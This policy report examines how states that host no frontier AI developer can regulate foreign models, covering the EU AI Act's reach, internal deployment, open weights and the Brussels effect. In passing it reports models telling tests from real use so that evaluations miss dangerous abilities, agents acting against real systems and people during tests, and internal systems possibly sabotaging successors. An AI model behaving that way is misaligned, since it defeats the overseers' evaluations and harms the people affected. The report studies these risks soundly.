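# How far states that build no frontier AI can regulate its development

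## What does it mean for a state to regulate models that are built abroad?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, but people, firms and governments in nearly every country use them. A government elsewhere may fear that such a model will help someone break into its power grid, or that local employers will use it to screen job applicants unfairly. The company that trained the model may have its offices, computers and most of its staff on another continent. What the government can require of that company depends on the law, on whether the company needs anything from the country, and on how the company's own government reacts.

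### How a company makes and releases a frontier model

In law, frontier models fall within a wider class, which the EU calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do many distinct tasks, and others can build them into their own products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the most capable members of that class. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators sometimes use the amount of computation in training instead. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

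The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. The developer first gathers and cleans text, images and other data from across the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In post-training, the developer refines the model with more specialised examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until the model meets its specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system OpenAI built around it. The developer then deploys the system, and afterwards monitors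 and updates it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Much of what a regulator would care about happens early in that sequence. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and that every product built on the model inherits them. A company can also deploy a model to its own staff long before any customer sees it. Outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made and tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that information about internal use is especially limited.

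How a model is released also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can later change or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer, and nobody can recall the copies.

In late 2026 the best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which make Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Prominent Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released models with open weights. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. That figure comes from a June 2025 count, but according to CNAS, American and Chinese companies had also developed virtually all of the top-ranked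 models on a public leaderboard in July 2026.

### Which states count as non-producing

A producing state is one where companies develop frontier models. A non-producing state hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate one at home. The definition does not depend on wealth, so Switzerland and Kenya are both non-producing states. Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, refer to "producer states" and "dependent states", and Schwab and colleagues describe countries that must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

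A country can have a national model without being a producing state. According to the CNAS (2026) index, 67 countries and the EU were backing "sovereign AI" projects by mid-2026. These are publicly funded efforts to build up domestic computing power, models or data. Most countries with model projects adapt an open-weight model from elsewhere. The index also lists 21 projects that train a model from scratch, all of them below the frontier.

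Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold to decide which jurisdictions host no frontier developer. A jurisdiction hosts none if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ operations or more by 30 July 2026. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (weight) that the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. South Korea's A.X K1, from a consortium led by SK Telecom, uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to CNAS's entry for it. By that rule, its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

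France is closer to the threshold. Its developer Mistral trains and releases its own models, and Schwab and colleagues call the country a boundary case, still below the threshold in July 2026. Mistral has since released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that it calls the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The release moved France into third place among countries for the capability of its models, according to Saillofest (2026, *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*).

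Neither fact settles whether France builds frontier AI. A third-place ranking doesn't show how far behind second place it is. A model with a trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token, but would need ten times as many tokens if it used only a tenth of them. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that Mensch, the company's chief executive, said in October that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months. He has good reason to present the company favorably, yet his statement implies that it is still behind. For now France is best classed as a non-producing state, though that may change. Becoming a producing state would do little to help it regulate developers in other countries, because inspecting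 Mistral would not show French officials what OpenAI is training.

Canada is simpler. Cohere, its main developer, also trains and releases general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues place it below the threshold as well.

The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and works on the frontier Gemini models, belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet. A test based on the developer's headquarters would count the UK as a producer if the developer is DeepMind, but not if it is Alphabet. Schwab and colleagues include the UK among their non-producing jurisdictions, which fits the second reading. In practice, the UK falls somewhere between the two categories. British law applies to DeepMind's London offices and employees, and neither Canada nor Japan has that authority over a frontier laboratory of that size. But Alphabet controls the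 money and the products, and it could move sensitive work to another country if British rules became a burden.

### Middle powers and middle-income states

"Middle power" is a looser term. Here it means a non-producing state with some influence over frontier AI through its market, industry, diplomacy or rules. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published by the London research institute Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it.

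A middle-income state is one that the World Bank places in its lower-middle or upper-middle income group, based on average national income, such as India, Kenya, Indonesia or Brazil. Many states are both middle-income and middle powers, which is one reason writers blur the two categories. The list in Chatham House's paper includes India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam alongside Sweden, Singapore and the UK. The policy writer Anton Leicht defined middle powers in 2025 as "advanced economies" with their own niche or source of leverage. Yet in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht counts India among them and offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, a group that also includes Indonesia and Brazil.

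Schwab and colleagues dropped the economic criterion from their definition of a middle power because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI companies among the twenty jurisdictions surveyed. That is a good reason, but income still affects what a state can do. Germany can pay for a testing laboratory, and developers would lose substantial revenue if it closed its market to them. Evidence about Germany or Japan is therefore of little use for judging what Kenya can do, even if all three are classed as middle powers.

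### Developers and deployers

Most laws on AI divide duties between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. The EU's AI Act calls these the provider and the deployer. As the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises the definitions, a provider develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is a provider, and a bank that uses a credit-scoring tool is a deployer. If a software firm built that tool on top of the model, the Act calls the firm a downstream provider.

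A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system (one used for a sensitive purpose that the Act lists, such as hiring), significantly modifies such a system, or starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose.

In late 2024, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer extended the terms "developer" and "deployer" from companies to countries. *Global AI Governance—Part 1* distinguishes "developer states", where companies train the large models, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use them. They counted perhaps two to four real developer states. Below these they saw a grey zone of countries with companies that modify models heavily enough to count as developers themselves. The upper boundary was unsettled, as their treatment of France shows. The first article groups France with the UK and the United Arab Emirates as a state with a few powerful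 models, while their second article, *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, names it beside the United States and China as a home of the most advanced companies.

Developer states correspond closely to producing states. "Non-producing" describes the other countries more exactly than "deployer", because it names what they lack, whereas American and Chinese firms deploy AI too. The distinction between developers and deployers is still useful for understanding enforcement. A state can write a rule for a foreign developer, but it may be unable to reach the people responsible or the company's assets. It doesn't have this problem with a hospital or a bank on its own territory. Hacker and colleagues concluded that non-producing states can regulate the use of AI with some confidence. They also accepted that controls on use cannot deal with every risk, which is why the developer abroad remains a concern.

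### Four parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is the ability to make a rule that applies to an actor, learn whether the actor obeys it, and impose a consequence if the actor does not. For a foreign developer, this capacity can be divided into four parts: legal jurisdiction, information about the model, leverage over the developer, and the ability to carry out a sanction.

A regulator in a non-producing state may want an American company to test, before release, whether its next model can break into computer networks without human help. To require the test, the regulator needs a law that applies to the company. States often write such laws, and Hacker and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and its data-protection regulation as examples of rules that cover foreign firms offering products in the territory. A foreign firm usually comes under the law by offering a product there. If the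 company keeps the model for its own staff, or never sells it in that country, the regulator may have no jurisdiction, although a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack the country's networks.

If the law does apply, the regulator has to know that the model exists, what the company tested and whether the results are reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they once did, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. To check the results itself rather than rely on the company's report, the regulator needs access to the model and people who can run the experiments, and it competes for those people with the companies it oversees.

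A state's leverage over a foreign AI company is whatever the company would lose by refusing to comply, such as revenue from a large market, a government contract, or a component it can get nowhere else. A country with few paying customers has little market leverage, and the company can launch there late or never. The state may also depend on the company's models. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users, including businesses and governments in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to such models is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days.

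A state can have leverage over a company without being able to carry out a sanction, and the reverse is also possible. A country with millions of subscribers has leverage, but the company has little to fear from breaking the country's rules if no authority there has the power to suspend sales or impose a fine. A small country may have a court that can fine the company's local subsidiary, but the fine may be too small to matter to the parent company.

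Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a state can have information about a foreign model without the power to act on it. The Chinese company released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with some safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Four days before the deadline for the weights, the British institute therefore had much of what the imagined regulator wants to know. But it has no enforcement powers, so it could not order Moonshot to withhold them.

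A state can get information about a model without a legal claim to it if the developer agrees to testing. The UK, Japan and Canada test models this way, according to Schwab and colleagues. This works as long as the developer sees an advantage in it. If the developer refuses, the regulator in the example can still issue an enforceable order forbidding its own hospitals and banks to use the untested model. But by then the company has already trained the model and may be selling it everywhere else.

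## Which stages of a model's life can a rule on deployment reach?

A rule on deployment applies when a company sells a model or otherwise makes it available. By then the company has already made most of the decisions that determine how dangerous the model is. Whether the rule can influence those decisions depends on what the law counts as deployment and what a company must produce before it may deploy. The EU's AI Act is the best text to study on this question. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no non-producing jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

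### What brings a foreign company under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of business, even if it charges nothing. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, and providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use.

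A further clause covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI system. A firm in Singapore that screens job applicants for a Spanish employer would come under the Act even if its software runs only in Singapore. But the clause mentions only AI systems, so a company that has only developed a model doesn't come under the Act merely because someone in Spain reads text the model generated.

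Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The scientific exemption is probably narrow. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. For the boundary, he looks to the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception, but not a model that a company uses to speed up work on its next product. Pistillo admits that the analogy is limited, since some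 purely scientific projects are enormous.

### Training and testing

Suppose a company in California starts training a model that it means to sell worldwide. Before release, the model may learn to break into computer networks, or a foreign government may steal its weights. The company controls the data, the chips and the schedule. Most governments abroad cannot yet apply a deployment rule to the company, because it has not offered the model to anyone in their territory.

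The EU claims authority at an earlier stage. Once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its strictest duties for models apply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and the company should estimate the computation before that run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission may learn of a model months before it is finished.

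A company could challenge this claim, because the guidelines don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. It could argue that Article 2(8) exempts everything it does before it markets the model. Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers a model at all from what the provider of a covered model must do before release. The Commission's position is strong for a company that plans to sell in Europe, but much weaker for one that has no such plan or abandons the model halfway.

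Testing has its own dangers, because testers give the model tools and ask it to do things that customers should never ask for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems and people during tests. The developer or its chosen tester controls the experiment. If an agent damages a country's computers, that country can use its ordinary criminal law against the company, but only afterwards.

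### Use inside the company

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The estimate comes from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a company's internal use of a model can be more dangerous than a public release. Employees often work with versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let the system change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. An employee could misuse this access, or the system could introduce faults into its successors. Nobody outside the company would notice, because customers and independent researchers can't use the system.

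A foreign government may have no legal claim over an AI system that a company uses only internally. Under Pistillo's reading of the EU AI Act, a California company that gave engineers in Dublin access to an internal system would come under the Act, because it would be supplying the system for its own use in the EU. The company might also come under the Act if only its American staff used the system but sent the results to Dublin. If the system and its output all stay in California, neither argument applies.

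Those arguments concern AI systems. For the model inside the system, much depends on the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, and this one supports both sides:

- A provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has thereby placed the model on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
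- Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Pistillo relies mainly on the first point, since a model is of little use to employees until someone connects it to tools and data. A company would cite the second. The Commission could answer with the third, which covers nearly every frontier model, although the company could argue that no obligation is "relevant" until it sells something. The Commission's guidelines take a middle position, treating internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

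AlphaEvolve shows how hard that test would be to apply. Google DeepMind built this coding agent on its Gemini models and used it to improve Google's data centres, chip designs and the training of Gemini itself. Whether that work was essential to a product or merely useful is a matter of opinion. Pistillo fairly concludes that whether the Act applies to internal use remains an open question.

Even a favorable ruling would leave the EU short of information. Under its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further,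 requiring large developers to send state officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Those officials may share the summaries, but the recipients Kwon and Casper list are all American.

### Release and integration

When the company offers customers the model through a website or a programming interface, users will write prompts to try to get around its safeguards. Others may hide instructions in web pages that the model reads. The company can still repair, restrict or withdraw the model.

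A foreign government's position is strongest at deployment, because the company wants customers in its territory. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it places a model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to the model, and to order the company to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

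Most people will use the model through another company's product. The company that builds the product decides what data the model sees and what actions it may take, while the developer still controls the model. If a Brazilian firm builds an American developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats the developer as the model's provider, even though the two companies dealt with each other outside Europe. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may use the model. The Brazilian firm then becomes the provider, and the EU can hold it responsible, though it may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

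A firm can also become a provider by modifying the model. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough measure is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁶, which is California's threshold for building a frontier model from scratch. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead, which is thirty times lower in this example. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test. When one does, the firm's documentation duties cover only the changes it made.

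### When the weights are public

Once the California company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train away the model's refusals. The developer is still the provider under the Commission's guidelines, even if it uploaded the model to another company's site, so on the day of release the law can place duties on it.

The Act places fewer obligations on developers who release models under a free and open-source licence, unless the models carry systemic risk. These developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission may therefore have no contact in Europe for the developer of a small open model from abroad.

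These exemptions don't apply to open models with systemic risk, but enforcement against their developers may be difficult. A company with no staff or income in Europe can ignore a fine, and no order to the company will remove copies people have already downloaded. Someone who trains away the safeguards will normally use a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission might still argue that this changed the model's systemic risk enough to make that person a provider, if it could identify them. In practice, the government can act only against those inside its borders, such as local hosting sites and the organisations that use the copies.

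### How a condition of sale can influence training

A rule that applies at the point of sale can still affect training if it requires evidence that the seller could only have created earlier. Under the Act, a developer's technical documentation must describe how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. A company that kept no records would struggle to reconstruct this information two years later, so developers have to plan for the rule before the first training run. The Act also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. A company that guarded the weights poorly during training cannot correct that on the day of release.

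The Code of Practice goes further, as Pistillo points out. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. So a European rule about sale could lead a developer in California to stop a training run, although the developer would decide which risks are acceptable.

Asking for this evidence may create little extra work for developers, because they already prepare much of it for other governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI and finds four duties in all of them: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks. Nearly all also call for security measures. A non-producing state that asks for the same documents adds little to a developer's work, so a refusal is harder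 to justify.

The method has no force over a company that doesn't want to sell in the country, and it comes too late for anyone harmed during a test. It also depends on the developer's judgment about when the evidence is out of date, because under the Code a developer reassesses a model when it has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds. Kwon and Casper describe how a company could retrain a model a little every day, and connect it to one more tool each week, without making a change it considers large enough to report.

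### Rules on the model, the use or the company

Legislators can decide who a rule covers based on the model, how people use it, or the company that makes it. Most of the debate over these options is American, and its participants assume that the legislature can reach the developers. The trade-offs between the options are different for a state that hosts no developers.

The 10²⁵ threshold is a model-based rule. Such rules put the burden on the few developers who made the model and can change it. They also spare local businesses, which matters to a country whose companies only buy AI. The main objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than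 the 10²⁶ operations that a California bill of that year had proposed as its threshold. Models like it improve when they have more time to answer, and a training threshold doesn't include that computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a similar argument when companies seemed to be getting less out of larger training runs. The problem exists even if larger runs still improve models, because a company can combine a larger run with more time to answer.

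The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first. Computation is also harder to measure from abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count failed runs, or the computation it uses to generate artificial training data. A regulator in the company's own country could audit the figure it reports, but a foreign regulator will usually have to accept it.

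Use-based rules apply to the hospital, employer or bank that uses the AI, and a non-producing state can often enforce them through regulators that already supervise those organisations. But users can seldom detect, let alone remove, a dangerous property that the model acquired in training. Such rules can also cover many ordinary activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under a bill considered in Texas in 2025, a small firm might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The United States at least profits from building the models. In a non-producing state, local firms would pay to comply with such a rule, and the foreign developer might not change anything.

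Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer company-based rules. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The rules could deal with everything risky the company does, including how it uses its AI internally, vets employees and protects training methods that a rival might steal. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often.

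Placing duties on the whole company is probably the best of the three approaches for the country where the company is based, but it is the hardest to apply from outside. A foreign regulator cannot inspect the company's offices, and it may not know how much a privately owned developer spends. It could still make company-wide duties a condition of sale, for example by requiring any developer above the spending limit to hand over the internal-use summaries it already writes for California. The regulator would then have information about models it cannot otherwise see. As with any condition of sale, though, a developer could avoid the requirement by not selling in that country.

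A state that builds no frontier AI has good reason to begin with rules on use, despite their drawbacks, because it can enforce them without anyone's cooperation. Rules on models and companies address the danger more directly, but they work only as far as the state can make the developer comply.

### A bank, a software firm and an American model

A bank in Portugal buys a credit-scoring tool from a software firm in Lisbon to help decide who gets personal loans. The firm built the tool on a closed model from an American developer, and the tool sends each application to the developer's servers for analysis. The firm wrote instructions for the model but didn't retrain it, so the firm is the provider of the tool and the developer is the provider of the model. The bank is the deployer. If the model carries systemic risk, their main duties are as follows.

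| Who owes the duty | What it must do | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Explain the model well enough for others to build on it | Software firm |
| American developer | Supply records of training and testing on request | AI Office and national authorities |
| American developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | AI Office |
| Software firm | Meet the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has deferred, and keep its contract | Portuguese authorities and the bank |
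| Bank | Use the tool properly and answer for its lending under banking law | Bank regulator and customers |

The bank's regulator can read the contract, inspect the bank's records and compare the loans that different applicants received. It can also order the bank to stop using the tool. It cannot see what the developer's engineers found in testing and chose not to write down, or how well the company guards the weights. It also may not know when the developer changes the model. An applicant's score could change from one day to the next although nobody in Portugal has touched the software. The regulator could look for such changes by having the bank submit the same invented applicants every week, but a different score would not explain what had caused it.

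If the regulator suspects the fault is in the model, it can't act against the developer under the Act's rules for models, because only the Commission can enforce those. The regulator has to persuade the AI Office to investigate.

In a country with no law on models, the first three rows of the table do not apply. The regulator can still tell the bank to demand more information from the software firm, and the bank can write that demand into its contract. But the firm can pass on only what the developer has agreed to give it, and a small firm buying on standard terms lacks the bargaining power to demand training records.

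## When does access to a market give a state a hold over a foreign developer?

The government of a large market might be able to make an American developer hand over its training records, because it can threaten to cut the developer off from every customer there. Whether the developer gives in depends on how much it earns in that market and how much compliance would cost it, there and elsewhere.

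The usual name for this kind of power is the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term in 2012 to explain why companies worldwide follow EU rules.

### The theory of the Brussels effect

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) argues that when the EU adopts a strict rule, a foreign company must either meet it or give up its European customers, and few can afford to lose those customers. Once a company has changed a product for Europe, it often finds one version cheaper to make than two. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production, including what it sold elsewhere, would meet the EU's chemicals law. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect follows when other governments adopt the rule too, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost.

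The theory has five conditions:

- **Market size.** The company earns a lot in the market compared with what it earns elsewhere.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The state has the expertise and resources to enforce its rules, and can shut out companies that break them.
- **Strict standards.** The state wants tougher rules than other large markets have.
- **Targets that cannot move away.** The rule applies to something that stays put, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital.
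- **Non-divisibility.** The company cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

A European rule changes what a company does elsewhere only if its product is non-divisible, meaning that the company can't practically keep a separate version for Europe. Compliance in Europe alone may be enough for a government that wants fair hiring software, but not for one that fears cyberattacks, since an attacker in another country could use the less restricted version against it.

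### How well frontier AI fits the conditions

Bradford judges a market's hold over a company by comparing the company's sales there with its sales elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on them, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted. The EU market, with 450 million consumers, is hard for an AI developer to ignore. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, accepts that the market is as attractive for AI as it was for social media and online shopping, but still finds the effect weaker, because governments now treat AI as industrial policy and want national models, and Europe increasingly acts as a collection of separate states. This division is a greater problem for subsidies than for the rules on frontier models, which the Commission enforces for the whole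 EU.

Few states have the capacity to enforce rules abroad. Hacker and colleagues call those that do "regulatory oligarchs". As of late 2024, even the EU had planned only €46.5 million for its AI Office, while the UK had set aside €116 million for an institute with no power to impose fines. A large population doesn't make up for a lack of capacity. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford tied regulatory capacity to income per person rather than to the size of the economy, and so expected China to take a long time to match the EU. The same reasoning applies to India.

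The EU's standards are still strict, but less so than in 2024. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. It did not delay the duties for frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a de facto effect particularly likely for the high-risk systems of large American technology companies, but this forecast remains untested because those companies now have more than a year before they must comply.

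"Strictest" is also hard to define when rules differ in kind. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* contrasts the EU's risk management and pre-sale checks with China's controls on content and labels for synthetic media. A company that meets the European rules has done little towards meeting the Chinese ones, so it has to build for each market separately.

Whether a developer can avoid a state's rules by moving depends on which activity the state regulates. Rules on sales still apply after a move, because customers such as Europe's hospitals and banks stay where they are. Training can move, and most of it already happens outside Europe. If France placed heavy duties on training within its borders, it would mainly burden Mistral, which could then train its next model abroad. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which governments that regulate separately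 risk splitting the market into incompatible regimes, but companies can exploit the differences between them.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts Bradford's theory for a more basic reason. The EU's privacy rules built on long-established law, so other governments had a clear standard to copy. The risks of AI are much less certain, and the AI Act mainly prescribes procedures. Crum therefore expects governments, including the EU, to watch one another's experiments and borrow selectively. The record so far fits that expectation better than Bradford's. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that the Act has inspired few other countries, with Peru the clearest exception.

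### Can a developer confine its safety measures to one market?

Bradford describes three kinds of non-divisibility. A merger is legally indivisible, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it. Data systems can be technically indivisible if a company cannot separate European users' data from everyone else's. Chemicals are economically indivisible if separate production lines cost too much. By contrast, film distributors could sell DVDs coded for each region, and employers can easily give longer holidays in one country than in another. Bradford warned in 2014 that new technology might let internet companies divide services that they could not at the time.

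Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that AI developers can meet one market's rules without extending the same protections to others, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can offer the same trained model in every market and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. A second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

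Schwab and colleagues contrast this with an October 2025 article by M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice would follow its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

The two disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, and thinks the EU could influence practice there if it specifies those changes early enough. The answer also differs from one safety measure to the next:

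| Measure | Can a developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The results hold everywhere, but the developer can limit who sees them |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Yes, if it maintains two versions |
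| Filtering users' prompts and the model's answers | Yes, by account or location |
| Reporting to regulators | Yes |

Security best supports Iradukunda's account, since a developer cannot protect the weights for Europeans alone. Training data is a weaker example. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data among the measures a developer can take to make a risk acceptable. A second training run would be so expensive that a developer that filtered the data for Europe would probably filter it for everyone. But it may be able to choose a cheaper measure, such as a filter on European accounts. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies add safeguards until the model meets the level of risk they have chosen. As long as developers can choose which safeguards to add, Christoph's account better describes what the EU can force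 them to do.

A developer's worldwide use of a measure also doesn't show that the EU caused it. AI Frontiers compares the Code's two main documents to the safety policies and model reports that leading companies already published. On that reading, much of the Code is existing practice written into European rules.

A state's documentation rules can spread abroad if one set of documents satisfies many governments. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) proposes that every report to the EU include a standard summary of how the developer tested the model. The summary would list the version tested, the testers' level of access, their methods and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether to accept the tests without repeating them. Developers would save money by preparing one package, and countries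 with small regulators would get evidence they could not have produced themselves. Christoph concedes that countries hoping to build an AI industry may prefer their own system even if it costs more.

### The comply-or-leave calculation

Bradford's account of the company's choice can be written as an inequality. Let L be the yearly profit a developer would lose by leaving a market, C the yearly cost of complying there, and S any cost that spreads to its other markets. The developer complies rather than leaves if

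L > C + S

Only profit that the developer cannot recover elsewhere counts towards L, its loss from leaving the market. A developer short of computing power, for instance, can use the chips freed by leaving to serve customers in other countries. Training costs don't reduce L, because the developer has to pay them whether or not it leaves. C, the net cost of complying, is lower if other regulators accept the same documents or if a reputation for compliance attracts customers.

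Suppose a developer has revenue of $68 billion a year, half of which is left after the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose also that it can recover none of its lost sales elsewhere and that local compliance costs $50 million a year.

| | Market with 20% of revenue | Market with 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue there | $13.6 billion | $680 million |
| Profit lost by leaving (L) | $6.8 billion | $340 million |
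| Profit earned in other markets | $27.2 billion | $33.7 billion |
| Share of that other profit a rule could cost before the company would leave | 24.8% | 0.9% |

If the rule requires only documents, S is zero and the company complies in both markets. Now suppose the rule requires a change to the model that cuts profits in all other markets by 2 percent, perhaps because the model becomes less useful to programmers. In the large market, compliance costs $594 million in total and leaving costs $6.8 billion, so the company complies. In the small market, compliance costs about $723 million and leaving costs $340 million, so the company leaves.

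The small market has a twentieth of the large market's sales but less than a twentieth of its power to change the model. Ignoring local costs, a state whose market provides a share s of a developer's profits can impose a worldwide cost of up to s/(1 − s) of the profits earned elsewhere. That comes to 25 percent for the large market and about 1 percent for the small one. Twenty small states that adopted and kept the same rule would together match the large one, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal to keep the model. Small states could also cooperate, as Hacker and colleagues propose, in international standards bodies, where each country's member usually has one vote.

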